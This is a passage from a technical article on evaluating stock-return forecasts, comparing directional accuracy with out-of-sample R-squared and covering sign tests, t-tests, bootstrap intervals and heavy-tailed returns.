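Real models rarely have high directional accuracy, so Zhang tests the formula with simulated sign forecasts on real returns. The data are daily log returns up to 30 January 2026, starting in January 1789 for the S&P 500 and in May 1896 for the Dow. Zhang estimates parameters on the first 80% of each series and evaluates the forecasts on the last 20%. He generates signs at 20 accuracy levels between 50% and 100%, with 100 random replications at each level, and multiplies each sign by a GARCH model's volatility forecast for that day.

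The S&P 500 has existed in its 500-stock form only since 1957, so the early part of a series that starts in 1789 is a reconstruction from older price records. If the observations are spread evenly over time, the evaluation period begins around 1978 for the S&P 500, after the reconstructed part, and around 2000 for the Dow. The reconstructed prices can still affect the GARCH parameters. An error in the overall level of predicted volatility would cancel out of Zhang's estimate of $\kappa$, but an error in how volatility changes from day to day would not.

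The forecasts differ in how Zhang scales them:

- Fitted forecasts are the sign times the predicted volatility times a multiplier estimated by least squares.
- Full-size forecasts use a multiplier that makes them as large, on average, as the actual moves.
- Hindsight forecasts also have a least-squares multiplier, but are three times as large when the sign turns out right as when it turns out wrong.

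Zhang shows the results as scatter plots around the theoretical curve. The same algebra gives the R-squared to expect in each case, here for the S&P 500's $\kappa$ of 0.55:

| Directional accuracy | Fitted | Full-size | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | −55% | 11% |
| 55% | 0.55% | −44% | 15% |
| 60% | 2.2% | −33% | 19% |
| 75% | 14% | 0% | 31% |
| 100% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

For the full-size forecasts, $f_t = D_t\sigma_t m$, which leaves out the factor $2p-1$. The average timing return is $\kappa(2p-1)$ times the average squared return, and the average squared forecast is $\kappa$ times it. From the identity with forecast scale in the ten-day example,

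$$R^2 = 2\kappa(2p-1) - \kappa = \kappa\,(4p-3),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. The threshold doesn't depend on $\kappa$, so heavier tails don't move it. More generally, forecasts that are a fraction $a$ of the typical move break even at an accuracy of $1/2 + a/4$. The S&P 500's average daily move is about 0.9%, so a forecaster with 55% accuracy does best with forecasts of about 0.09% and falls behind the zero forecast above 0.18%. A model that forecasts realistic-looking daily moves of around 1% will almost certainly have a negative R-squared.

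The fitted forecasts mostly follow the curve, but Zhang finds that some of them also have a negative R-squared, when the correct sign predictions fall in calm periods. This can happen because the multiplier is estimated on earlier data. A multiplier fitted on the evaluation days could never give an R-squared below zero. The hindsight forecasts lie far above the curve, with an R-squared of about 11% even when their signs are random. Nobody could make these forecasts in practice, because their size depends on whether the sign will be right.

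Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, also derive a 75% threshold, but in a different way. They assume that returns are normal and that the forecast is a multiple of the true return plus independent noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the returns, the forecast needs 75% directional accuracy to match the zero forecast. With half as much noise, it needs 58.3%. These thresholds are the same for any loss that depends only on the size of the error and rises with it, such as squared error, absolute error or Huber loss. In their example with a multiple of 0.1 and noise half as large as the returns, the forecast has the right sign about 56% of the time, but its mean absolute error is 0.826, against 0.795 for the zero forecast.

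Pfeffer and colleagues see this as a flaw in symmetric losses and propose a loss that penalises forecasts less for overshooting in the right direction. For evaluation, shrinking the forecasts is simpler and works whenever the uncentred correlation is positive. A negative R-squared from a forecaster with 56% directional accuracy is good evidence that the forecasts are too large, but only weak evidence that their signs are useless.

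### When the right calls come on quiet days

Zhang's formula assumes that directional accuracy is the same for small and large moves. Suppose an index moves by 0.5% on half the days and 2% on the other half, and every forecast is either +0.125% or −0.125%. That is the best fixed size if accuracy is 55% on both kinds of day. All five forecasters below are right 55% of the time overall.

| Accuracy on quiet days | Accuracy on volatile days | Uncentred correlation | R-squared against zero |
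|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45% | −0.02 | −1.0% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.03 | −0.1% |
| 55% | 55% | 0.09 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| 45% | 65% | 0.19 | 2.5% |

The forecaster in the top row loses money even though it is right more than half the time, because a wrong call on a volatile day loses four times as much as a right call on a quiet day earns. Forecaster A's missed crash was an extreme case of the same effect.

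A constant $p$ is also a restrictive assumption. If a forecaster is right 60% of the time on half the days and 50% on the rest, and knows which days are which, the best plan is to forecast zero on the uncertain days. Average accuracy, counting those days as coin tosses, is still 55%, but R-squared is $\kappa$ times the average of $(2p_t-1)^2$, or 1.1% for the S&P 500, twice what the formula gives. The revised version of Zhang's paper, *A Nontrivial Upper Bound on the Out-of-Sample $R^2$ in Return Forecasting* (2026), presents a quadratic function of directional accuracy as an upper bound, and reports that common models stay within it in several forecasting scenarios. This suggests that common models have little ability to identify the days when their forecasts are more accurate, but a forecaster who could identify them could exceed $\kappa(2p-1)^2$.

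Independence also fails in the simplest model of a predictable return. Suppose each day's return is normal, with a mean slightly above or slightly below zero, and the forecaster knows which. Large moves go in the forecast direction more often than small ones do. If the forecaster is right 55% of the time overall, the forecast has the right sign on about 51% of days when the index moves by a tenth of a standard deviation and on about 62% of days when it moves by two standard deviations. R-squared is 1.6%, about two and a half times what Zhang's formula gives for normal returns. With Student t noise, a tail index of 4 and the same 55% accuracy, R-squared falls to 0.9%, because the most extreme moves of a heavy-tailed variable are nearly as likely to go against a small mean as with it.

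### The arcsine rule

In the normal example, the forecasts are all the same size. If they vary in size and are jointly normal with returns, both with mean zero, directional accuracy depends only on their correlation $\rho$:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) trace the result to William Sheppard in 1899 and prove it by rotation in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*. After rescaling, the return is $\rho$ times the forecast plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an independent normal variable. If we plot the forecast and that other variable as coordinates, the points are spread equally in every direction around the origin, so the probability that a point falls in a wedge is the wedge's angle divided by $2\pi$. The forecast and the return have opposite signs in two wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The probability of a wrong sign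 is thus $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula.

The rule also holds for every elliptical distribution with mean zero. We get these distributions by multiplying a normal pair by a common random factor, such as the day's volatility. The factor can make the tails as heavy as we like, but it is positive, so it never changes a sign.

Under this rule, a correlation of 0.05 gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a correlation of 0.10 gives 53.2%. An accuracy of 55% takes a correlation of 0.156, so the best possible R-squared is 2.4%. The table collects what 55% accuracy implies under the different assumptions:

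| Assumption about forecasts and returns | Best R-squared at 55% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right calls independent of the size of the move (S&P 500 $\kappa$) | 0.55% |
| Known small mean, Student t noise with tail index 4 | 0.9% |
| Known small mean, normal noise | 1.6% |
| Forecasts and returns jointly normal | 2.4% |

R-squared is small in every row, which supports Zhang's main point. But it varies by a factor of more than four across the rows, so directional accuracy alone does not determine it. If the measured accuracy is much higher than the arcsine rule predicts from the correlation, the correct calls probably fall on small moves, or the market rose for most of the sample. If it is lower, a few large days may account for most of the correlation.

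### Predictable signs without a predictable mean

So far, a right sign has come from knowing something about the mean return. Christoffersen and Diebold (2003), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, show that signs can be predictable when the mean never changes. If returns are normal with a constant mean $\mu$ and a volatility $\sigma_t$ that varies, then

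$$P(\text{up}) = \Phi(\mu/\sigma_t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a positive mean, a rise is more likely in calm periods than in turbulent ones.

Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, report that holding the S&P 500 from May 1981 to December 2021 returned 12.65% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15.00%. This is about 1.05% a month with a standard deviation of 4.33%, which makes the probability of an up month about 60%. The probability would be 64% in a calm month with a volatility of 3%, and 55% in a turbulent one with a volatility of 8%. The best forecast for squared error is 1.05% in every month, and the more likely sign is always up, so knowing the volatility improves neither R-squared nor directional accuracy. It would help only someone who states or trades on the probability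 itself, for example with an option that pays a fixed amount if the index rises.

Christoffersen and Diebold look for this effect in daily data from January 1986 to May 2003 on the S&P 100, an index of the largest US companies. They relate the sign of the next 30 days' excess return to the VIX, a measure of expected volatility derived from option prices. The estimated probability of a positive excess return ranges from 51% during the 1987 crash to 72% in the mid-1990s. This range may overstate what a forecaster could have achieved at the time, because the probabilities were fitted to the same data and the 17 years contain only about 210 non-overlapping 30-day periods.

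They also find that this way of predicting signs works best at intermediate horizons. The mean daily return is negligible next to daily volatility, and over a year volatility itself is hard to predict. In their simulations, the correlation between sign forecasts and outcomes is highest at two to three months, but it stays below 0.1.

Skewness can make signs predictable even when the mean is zero. Take a return that is +1% with a probability of 90% and −9% with a probability of 10%. Its mean is zero, so no forecast has a lower expected squared error than a forecast of zero. A forecast of +1% is right 90% of the time but has an R-squared of −11%. Zhang's formula would give +23%, since $\kappa$ is 0.36 here, but the actual R-squared is lower because all the wrong calls fall on the largest moves. For milder skewness, the approximation that Christoffersen and Diebold use puts the probability that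 a zero-mean return is positive at about $\frac{1}{2} - \text{skewness}/15$. The S&P 500's daily skewness of −0.35 would make that 52.3%. This is 2.3 percentage points better than a coin toss, a larger gain than many forecasting models achieve.

### Always-up forecasts and the Pesaran-Timmermann test

In a market that tends to go up, always forecasting a rise requires no information and is right more than half the time. The advantage grows with the horizon, because the mean return grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation only with the square root of time. With the 1981–2021 figures and normal returns, this forecast would be right on about 52% of days, 60% of months and 80% of years. A model with 75% accuracy on annual returns could therefore be less accurate than always forecasting a rise.

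Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, compare accuracy with what the same mix of forecasts would achieve by chance. If the market rises in a share $u$ of periods and the forecaster predicts a rise in a share $v$, independent forecasts would be right with a probability of

$$P^* = uv + (1-u)(1-v).$$

The test statistic is the actual accuracy $\hat P$ minus $P^*$, divided by its standard error. For $n$ periods the squared standard error is approximately

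$$\frac{P^*(1-P^*) - (2u-1)^2 v(1-v) - (2v-1)^2 u(1-u)}{n},$$

where the subtracted terms are there because $u$ and $v$ are themselves estimates. The test makes no assumption about the distribution of returns, since only signs enter it.

Suppose an index rises in 60% of 400 months, and a forecaster predicts a rise in half of them and is right 56% of the time. The accuracy expected by chance, $P^*$, is 50%, so the test statistic is 0.06/0.0245, or about 2.4, which is significant at the 5% level. A forecaster who always predicted a rise would be right 60% of the time, but $P^*$ would also be 60% and the standard error would be zero, so the statistic would be 0/0. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* notes that the statistic is undefined whenever all the forecasts, or all the outcomes, have the same sign.

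Forecasts can pass the test and still not be worth following. In this example, the index rose in 66% of the months after a forecast of "up" and in 54% after a forecast of "down". The forecasts are informative, but the index rose more often than not even after a forecast of "down". Always forecasting a rise would be more accurate, and probably more profitable than selling the index in the "down" months.

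The test also cannot detect predictability that comes from volatility. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that it treats a probability of 50.01% the same as one of 99.99%, and very differently from one of 49.99%. Their probabilities for the S&P 100 never drop below 50%, so the sign forecasts are always up.

*Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023) uses a version of the test that pools many series and reports it next to a test of squared errors, so disagreements between the two are easy to see. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2019), in *Are financial returns really predictable out-of-sample?*, propose a bootstrap test of directional accuracy. In their simulations, its false-positive rate is closer to the intended level than that of existing tests, and it detects real skill more often.

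### Modelling sign and size together

Zhang starts from a sign forecast and asks what size it should have. Brou and Luger build forecasts from the same two parts. They write the return as $r_t = M_t(2S_t - 1)$, where $S_t$ is 1 for a positive return and 0 otherwise, so the mean forecast is

$$E(r_t) = 2E(M_tS_t) - E(M_t).$$

If sign and size were independent, this would be $(2P(\text{up})-1)E(M_t)$, which is Zhang's best forecast. Brou and Luger allow sign and size to be related. One equation predicts the size of the move from economic variables, and another predicts the sign from the same variables and the size. The size is not known in advance, so they average the sign equation's predictions over all the sizes the first equation allows.

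A linear regression can miss much of a return's predictability when one variable determines the return's sign and another determines its size. In a toy example where the two variables together predict the return perfectly, the best linear regression gives the size variable a coefficient of zero and explains only about 40% of the variance. Monthly S&P 500 data contain weaker hints of this pattern. From 1948 to 2021, the short-term interest rate had a correlation of −0.14 with the sign of the next month's excess return and −0.10 with the return itself. The yield gap between riskier and safer corporate bonds had a correlation of 0.17 with the size of the move and only 0.02 with the return.

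Brou and Luger estimate their models on 400 months at a time and forecast the next month, which gives 487 forecasts. They compare them with the historical mean, using between one and eight predictors:

| Number of predictors | Linear regression, squared error | Sign-and-size model, squared error | Sign-and-size model, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24% | 0.19% | 1.25% |
| 3 | −1.52% | 0.83% | 1.18% |
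| 5 | −3.52% | 0.88% | 0.78% |
| 7 | −5.80% | −0.42% | 0.34% |

The entries are out-of-sample R-squared, calculated with absolute instead of squared errors in the last column. The sign-and-size model does better than the regression throughout, but none of its gains in squared error is statistically significant. Its gains in absolute error are significant only with one or two predictors.

The dependence between sign and size seems to contribute little to these gains. Models that instead link the two through a copula (a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one) do about as well, and the correlation between the sign and the size of the monthly return is only −0.011. This near-zero correlation is also some evidence for Zhang's assumption. A forecaster who always predicts a rise is right whenever the month is up, so right calls were about as common in months with large moves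 as in months with small ones. A normal return with a constant positive mean and a 55% chance of a rise would have a correlation of about +0.08, more than two standard errors higher. This evidence covers only monthly returns and a forecaster who always predicts a rise.

Brou and Luger also simulate an investor who holds the index when the forecast is positive and Treasury bills otherwise, and who pays 0.1% for each switch. With three predictors, $1 invested in May 1981 grows to $181.68 by the end of 2021, against $104.63 for holding the index throughout. The difference is about 1.4 percentage points a year, and the improvement in return relative to risk is significant at the 5% level. However, three was the best of the eight numbers of predictors they tried, and the gains were weaker with four to six, so an investor choosing how many to use in 1981 should have expected less.

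## One year of daily forecasts: reading bootstrap intervals and the mean-error t-test

Brou and Luger had 40 years of monthly forecasts and still could not show that their gains in squared error were not due to chance. Many evaluations of daily forecasts cover only one year, or about 250 trading days. Over a period that short, a skilled forecaster can easily appear to have no skill.

Suppose daily returns have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.05%, so the forecast scale $k$ is 0.05, and their true correlation with returns is also 0.05. Forecasts and returns are jointly normal and independent from day to day. Because $k$ equals the correlation, the forecasts have the ideal size. The true R-squared against zero is therefore $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$, and the arcsine rule gives a directional accuracy of 51.6%. These forecasts are useful, since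 a trader with positions proportional to them would earn an average yearly profit of about 0.8 times the profit's yearly standard deviation, before costs.

| Measure | True value | Standard error over 250 days | 95% of years fall between | Chance of looking worse than no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional accuracy | 51.6% | 3.2 points | 45.4% and 57.8% | 29% |
| Correlation | 0.05 | 0.063 | −0.07 and 0.17 | 21% |
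| R-squared against zero | 0.25% | 0.63 points | −1.0% and 1.5% | 35% |

The standard error of directional accuracy is that of the share of heads in 250 fair coin tosses, $\sqrt{0.25/250}$. For a correlation near zero it is about $1/\sqrt{250}$. R-squared depends on the daily difference between the benchmark's squared error and the model's, $2f_tr_t - f_t^2$. The standard deviation of this difference is about $2k$ times the average squared return, so the standard error of R-squared is about $2k/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1/15.8. Larger forecasts therefore make R-squared noisier as well as lower. With $k = 0.2$ and the same correlation, the true R-squared would be −2% and its standard error 2.5 points.

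In about 13% of years, this forecaster would have a positive uncentred correlation and a negative R-squared. That happens whenever the sample value of $c$ falls between 0 and $k/2 = 0.025$. Sampling noise alone can therefore make the two measures disagree, even with normal returns and forecasts of the right size.

### How many days it takes

To detect an effect with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For directional accuracy of 52%, this means

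$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}900 \text{ days},$$

or more than 19 years. For a correlation of 0.05 it means $2.8^2/0.05^2 \approx 3{,}100$ days, or more than 12 years. The forecaster in the example is right on only 51.6% of days, and showing that would take about 7,700 days. With normal returns, counting signs is slower than measuring correlation by a factor of $\pi^2/4$, about 2.5, because it ignores the size of the forecasts and the returns. A positive R-squared takes longer still to establish, as the US equity premium will show.

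Volatility clustering can remove the correlation's advantage over the sign count. If the forecaster scales each forecast by that day's predictable volatility, large forecasts coincide with large returns, and the correlation becomes noisier. Its variance rises by a factor of about 2.8, a rough estimate obtained by dividing the kurtosis of Li and Peng's S&P 500 losses before they removed volatility clustering by the kurtosis after. The standard error of a one-year correlation would then be about 0.105 instead of 0.063, and detecting a correlation of 0.05 would take about 8,700 days, while the sign count would still need no more than 7,700.

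### The mean-error t-test

Many evaluations also report a t-test on the mean error. The test divides the average of $r_t - f_t$ by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and rejects the null hypothesis if the result is beyond about ±1.97. The null hypothesis is that the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average, so the test does not measure forecasting skill.

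In the example, the errors have a standard deviation of almost exactly 1%, so the standard error of their mean is 0.063% a day. A bias has to be about 0.18% a day for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That adds up to about 45% a year, which would be obvious without a test.

The table compares four forecasts over 250 days, with a true mean return of zero.

| Forecast | True mean error | Standard error | Chance of passing the test | True R-squared |
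|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0.063% | 95% | 0 |
| The example forecaster | 0 | 0.063% | 95% | +0.25% |
| Always +0.2% | −0.2% | 0.063% | 12% | −4% |
| Random, around +0.2% with standard deviation 2% | −0.2% | 0.141% | 71% | −404% |

The last two forecasts have the same bias, but the random one passes the mean-error t-test six times as often because its errors vary so much that the bias is hard to detect. Adding noise to a biased model's forecasts can therefore make it more likely to pass.

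The zero forecast usually passes the mean-error t-test even when it is biased. The S&P 500's daily returns have a mean of 0.024% and a standard deviation of 1.22%, so the zero forecast is too low by an average of 0.024% a day, but it would still pass in about 94% of years. Detecting that bias with 80% probability would take about 20,000 days, or 80 years. Biases of opposite sign also cancel, so a model that forecasts 1% too high for six months and 1% too low for the next six has a mean error of zero.

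One very large return makes the t-test less likely to reject a mean error of zero. If a single error $x$ is far larger than all the others, the mean error is about $x/n$ and its standard error is about $|x|/n$, so the t-statistic is close to +1 or −1 however large $x$ is. On the ten days with a crash, the t-statistics are −1.03 for A, −0.87 for B and −0.85 for the zero forecast. The test rejects none of the three, although their average errors are around −1% a day.

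So a pass shows neither that the forecasts are accurate nor that they are unbiased. A rejection is more informative, since it points to a large error in the level of the forecasts. Testing for skill requires a different series, such as the timing returns or the loss differentials. The next section applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the loss differentials.

### A t-test for moderately heavy tails

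The t-test relies on the mean being roughly normal, and heavy tails can make this approximation poor even when the variance is finite. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, proposes a replacement for samples of at least 50 independent observations. It treats the sum of all but the eight largest and eight smallest values as normal, and models those 16 values with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values of a sample behave when the tail follows a power law.

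Under the null hypothesis of a zero mean, the values left after removing the extremes no longer average zero. If we remove the largest gains, for example, the rest average slightly less than zero, by an amount that depends on how heavy the removed tail is. Müller's test uses the sizes of the extremes to judge how large that shift could be. Each tail has an unknown location, scale and shape, and Müller searched numerically for a rule that keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen level for a wide range of these six parameters.

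The simulations draw samples whose true mean is zero and count how often each test wrongly rejects at the 5% level.

| Distribution | t-test, 100 values | Müller's test, 100 values | t-test, 500 values | Müller's test, 500 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Student t, tail index 3 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| One heavy tail (Pareto), index 2.5 | 11.5% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 4.1% |

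The t-test does well on the symmetric Student t distribution, which is about as heavy-tailed as daily returns, but badly on the lopsided one. Müller cites a proof by Bakirov and Székely that the 5% t-test stays valid in small samples for any normal variable whose scale varies at random. Daily returns roughly fit this description because much of their heaviness comes from changing volatility and their skewness is mild. So for the mean error of daily forecasts, the ordinary t-test's main weakness is low power, which Müller's test doesn't improve. On the Student t distribution, the confidence intervals from Müller's test were 37% longer than the t-test's with 100 observations and 13% longer with 500, after a correction that gives the t-test exactly the right error rate.

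Müller's test is more useful for lopsided series, such as the timing returns of a model that, like forecaster A, makes small gains on most days and a large loss in a crash. The test needs independent observations, so if the days are dependent, an analyst could add up each week's values, and a year would then just reach the minimum of 50. It also needs an assumption about the tails, because Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no sample, however large, supports conclusions about a mean if the distribution could be anything. An event too rare to have occurred yet could change the mean by any amount. Müller assumes that the unseen part of the tail follows the same power law as the seen part.

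### The bootstrap, step by step

Formulas for standard errors exist for the simpler measures. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of almost any measure by treating the sample as if it were the population and drawing new samples from it. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the basic version, which works like this for a year of forecasts:

1. Keep each day's forecast and return together as a pair.
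2. Draw 250 days at random with replacement, so that some days appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute directional accuracy, correlation and R-squared on the drawn days, including a new denominator for R-squared.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the 10,000 values is the bootstrap standard error, and the range of their middle 95% is the percentile interval.

The bootstrap resamples each forecast together with its return because the measures describe the relationship between the two. This also preserves any tendency for large forecasts to coincide with large returns, so the bootstrap accounts for the resulting extra variance of the correlation without a special formula.

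A permutation test instead shuffles the forecasts against the returns to show how the measures would look if the two had no link. In the example, shuffled forecasts would have an average R-squared of $-k^2 = -0.25\%$ rather than zero, so a forecast could pass the permutation test and still have a larger squared error than the zero forecast.

Each bootstrap draw should also compute the same quantity as the headline figure. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026), which compares models that forecast the whole distribution of returns, reports a 6.42% improvement in one case, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The improvement is one minus a ratio of losses. The headline figure is a simple average over test periods, but the bootstrap recomputes the ratio on each resample, and one very noisy result pulled the bootstrap average well below 6.42%. The bootstrap resampled only the five test periods, so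 any given period is missing from about a third of the resamples. *More Mentions, Less Information?* (2026), on volatility forecasts that use Reddit posts, avoids the mismatch by adding up the losses before taking a single ratio.

Neither procedure is wrong about what it measures, but most bootstrap intervals leave out the uncertainty from estimating the model. A model trained on a slightly different history would have issued different forecasts. *More Mentions, Less Information?* keeps its forecasts fixed and says that its intervals reflect the noise in the evaluation, not the uncertainty from re-estimating the models.

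### Blocks for dependent days

Drawing single days destroys any dependence between neighbouring days. The remedy is to draw blocks of consecutive days. *More Mentions, Less Information?* uses a circular block bootstrap, in which a block that runs past the end of the year continues from the beginning, so that every day has the same chance of selection. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses the stationary bootstrap, where block lengths are random, with an average of

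$$L = \max(h, T^{1/3}),$$

rounded to a whole number, for a forecast horizon of $h$ and $T$ observations. For 250 one-day forecasts this gives blocks of about six days.

For one-day forecasts, resampling in blocks often changes the interval little. Volatility clusters, but if the sign of tomorrow's error is unpredictable, the timing returns on different days are nearly uncorrelated, and their average has about the same variance as if the days were independent. Blocks matter a lot when the forecasts overlap. Someone who forecasts the next 20 days' return every day makes 250 forecasts a year, and each shares 19 of its 20 days with the next. The rule therefore sets the average block at 20 days or more, which leaves only about a dozen blocks in a year.

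### Percentile and studentised intervals

Write $\hat\theta$ for the estimate from the actual data and $\hat\theta^*$ for the estimate from a resample. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the $\hat\theta^*$. The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, also computes a standard error $\hat S^*$ within each resample. It takes the percentiles $q$ of $(\hat\theta^* - \hat\theta)/\hat S^*$ and uses them in place of the ±1.96 of the normal distribution:

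$$\left(\hat\theta - q_{97.5}\,\hat S,\;\; \hat\theta - q_{2.5}\,\hat S\right).$$

The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval because, if resampled estimates tend to be far above the original estimate, measured in their own standard errors, the original estimate may also be far above the truth.

Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples. With the five test periods of *Heads, Not Backbones*, a percentile interval for a mean would be only about 63% as wide as the ordinary t interval. It would have to run from about the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile to match the t interval's width. With 250 days this fault is negligible, but skewness remains a problem. Hesterberg says a t interval needs 5,000 observations when the population is skewed, rather than the textbook 30.

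Studentising helps with skewness, though less as the tails get heavier. With the skewed distribution in Müller's simulations, a studentised bootstrap test wrongly rejected 9.2% of the time at 100 observations and 6.8% at 500. This is better than the t-test's 11.5% and 7.9% but worse than the 3.6% and 4.1% of Müller's own test. He also proves that the studentised bootstrap converges no faster than the normal approximation when the tail index is between 2 and 3, whereas it converges faster when the third moment is finite. The normal approximation is poor mainly because of rare samples that contain an enormous value. Most samples don't contain such a value, so resampling them can't reproduce it. Daily returns, with an index near 3, are on the border between the two cases.

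### What one jump day does to the bootstrap

Suppose one day in the example year has a return of −10% and a forecast of +0.5%. That forecast is ten times the usual size, which could happen if the model made larger forecasts in a volatile week. If the other 249 days have exactly the expected R-squared of 0.25%, the R-squared for the whole year is −2.8%.

Each of the 250 draws in a bootstrap resample has a 1/250 chance of picking the jump day, so the number of times that day appears is approximately Poisson with mean 1.

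| Copies of the jump day | Share of resamples | Typical R-squared | Spread around it (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +0.25% | 0.6 points |
| 1 | 37% | −2.8% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 18% | −4.4% | 0.4 points |
| 3 or more | 8% | −5.5% or lower | 0.3 points |

The gaps between these values are larger than the spreads, so a histogram of the 10,000 R-squareds would have several humps, one for each number of copies. Almost no resample would have an R-squared near −1.2%, although this is well inside the percentile interval of about −5.9% to +1.2%.

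The studentised interval is far wider, from about −17% to +1.7%. Resamples without the jump have an R-squared 3 points above the original estimate and a standard error of only 0.6 points, which puts them almost 5 of their own standard errors from that estimate. A sample can look precise simply because it missed a jump, and the interval extends so far down to allow for the possibility that the actual year missed an even worse one. I would not read −17% as a sensible estimate of how bad the model could be, since one day produced nearly all of it, but a wide interval is still a more honest summary of this year than a narrow one.

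If the jump's forecast were the usual size, 0.05%, resamples with and without the jump would differ by only about 0.4 points. That is less than the spread within each group, so the humps would merge into one. As a rule of thumb, separate humps appear when the jump's size in standard deviations, multiplied by the ratio of its forecast's size to the usual size, is more than about $2\sqrt{n}$. For a 10-standard-deviation jump in 250 days, the forecast has to be more than about three times its usual size.

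Directional accuracy barely reacts. An extra copy of the jump day changes it by 0.4 points, against a standard error of 3.2.

### When the variance is infinite

More data normally cures the trouble with one jump, because each day's share of the total shrinks. If the variance is infinite, it doesn't. Athreya (1987) and Knight (1989) showed that the bootstrap of the mean then fails however long the sample is. Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev (2025), in *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests*, give the limit of the standardised bootstrap mean for symmetric tails with an index between 1 and 2:

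$$\frac{\sum_k \delta_k Z_k (M_k^* - 1)}{\sqrt{\sum_k Z_k^2}}.$$

Here $Z_k$ is the relative size of the $k$-th largest observation, $\delta_k$ is its sign and $M_k^*$ is the number of times it appears in the resample. The signs and sizes come from the sample and stay fixed while the bootstrap runs. Two analysts with separate samples from the same process would therefore get different bootstrap distributions, even with millions of observations each. If the variance were finite, both would get the same normal curve. Sohrabi and Zarepour (2018), in *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction*, attribute the failure to the random counts. A valid bootstrap would need every $M_k^*$ to be 1, but the counts have the same Poisson distribution as the jump day above.

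Daily returns have a finite variance, so the bootstrap of the mean error works in large samples. It fails for the average squared error, because squared errors have a tail index of only about 1.5. Whether it works for R-squared depends on the forecasts, because R-squared depends on $2f_tr_t - f_t^2$. This term has a finite variance if the forecasts have a fixed maximum size, but if they grow in proportion to volatility, $f_tr_t$ can also have a tail index near 1.5. Capping the forecasts therefore makes the interval for R-squared more reliable, whether or not it improves accuracy.

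*Inference under random limit bootstrap measures* (2019) shows that a bootstrap with a random limit can still give valid inference if the statistic's own distribution, given some feature of the data, has the same random limit. For the mean error, one way to do this is to keep every day once and multiply its deviation from the mean by +1 or −1 at random. If the errors are symmetric, this reproduces how the mean varies given the sizes of the errors that occurred, but it does not account for sizes that did not occur.

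Cavaliere and colleagues use the bootstrap's failure to test whether the usual theory holds. If it does, the bootstrap distribution of a standardised estimate is close to normal, so they draw $m$ bootstrap values and measure the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the normal one. The number of draws has to be small relative to the sample. With too many, the test would detect the harmless departures from normality that every finite sample has, and its result would depend on the data in a way that biases any later test. When the concern is infinite variance, they suggest that $m$ could grow as slowly as $\ln n$, which for 250 days is only five or six draws.

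With so few draws, the test can't detect much. The paper's example is a regression with 200 observations and weak instruments (variables that are poor predictors of the one they stand in for). The test found the problem in 37% of samples with about 14 draws and in 93% with 200 draws, but with 200 draws its false-alarm rate was also about 10% instead of 5%. The result also depends on the random draws, so the paper suggests repeating the test many times and reporting how often it rejects. For a single year of forecasts, a histogram of all 10,000 bootstrap values is probably more useful, and several humps are enough reason not to rely on a percentile interval.

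Several methods can repair the bootstrap. The next section covers subsampling, which draws fewer days than the sample holds, along with the won-dollar forecasts. Sohrabi and Zarepour replace the mean with a robust estimate for which the ordinary bootstrap works, but like the Huber mean, that estimate differs from the mean when errors are lopsided. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, keep the mean and model the tail. They studied spending by groups of eBay users. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000 in a week but accounted for 20% of all spending, and the fitted tails of two thirds of the groups had infinite variance. Their bootstrap resamples ordinary observations and draws extreme ones from a fitted power-law tail, so a resample can contain values larger than any in the data.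 Applying it to return forecasts would also require assuming what the model would have forecast on the invented days, and that assumption would determine R-squared.

### A standard error for out-of-sample R-squared

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, derive a standard error by formula. The delta method approximates the variance of a ratio, here the model's mean squared error (MSE) over the benchmark's (MST), from the variances of the two parts and their covariance:

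$$\text{Var}(R^2) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(MSE)}{MST^2} + \frac{MSE^2\,\text{Var}(MST)}{MST^4} - \frac{2\,MSE\,\text{Cov}(MSE, MST)}{MST^3}.$$

They estimate the variance of the MSE by cross-validation, take the variance of the MST to be $2\,MST^2/(n-1)$, and estimate the correlation between the two by resampling. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In their simulations, with normal data and 20 to 100 observations, these intervals covered the true value about as often as they should, while bootstrap intervals were too short in some settings. The two methods can also differ a lot on real data. When gene activity was used to predict the number of leaves on 62 rapeseed plants, R-squared was 0.19, with a standard error of 0.25 by the formula and 0.15 by the bootstrap.

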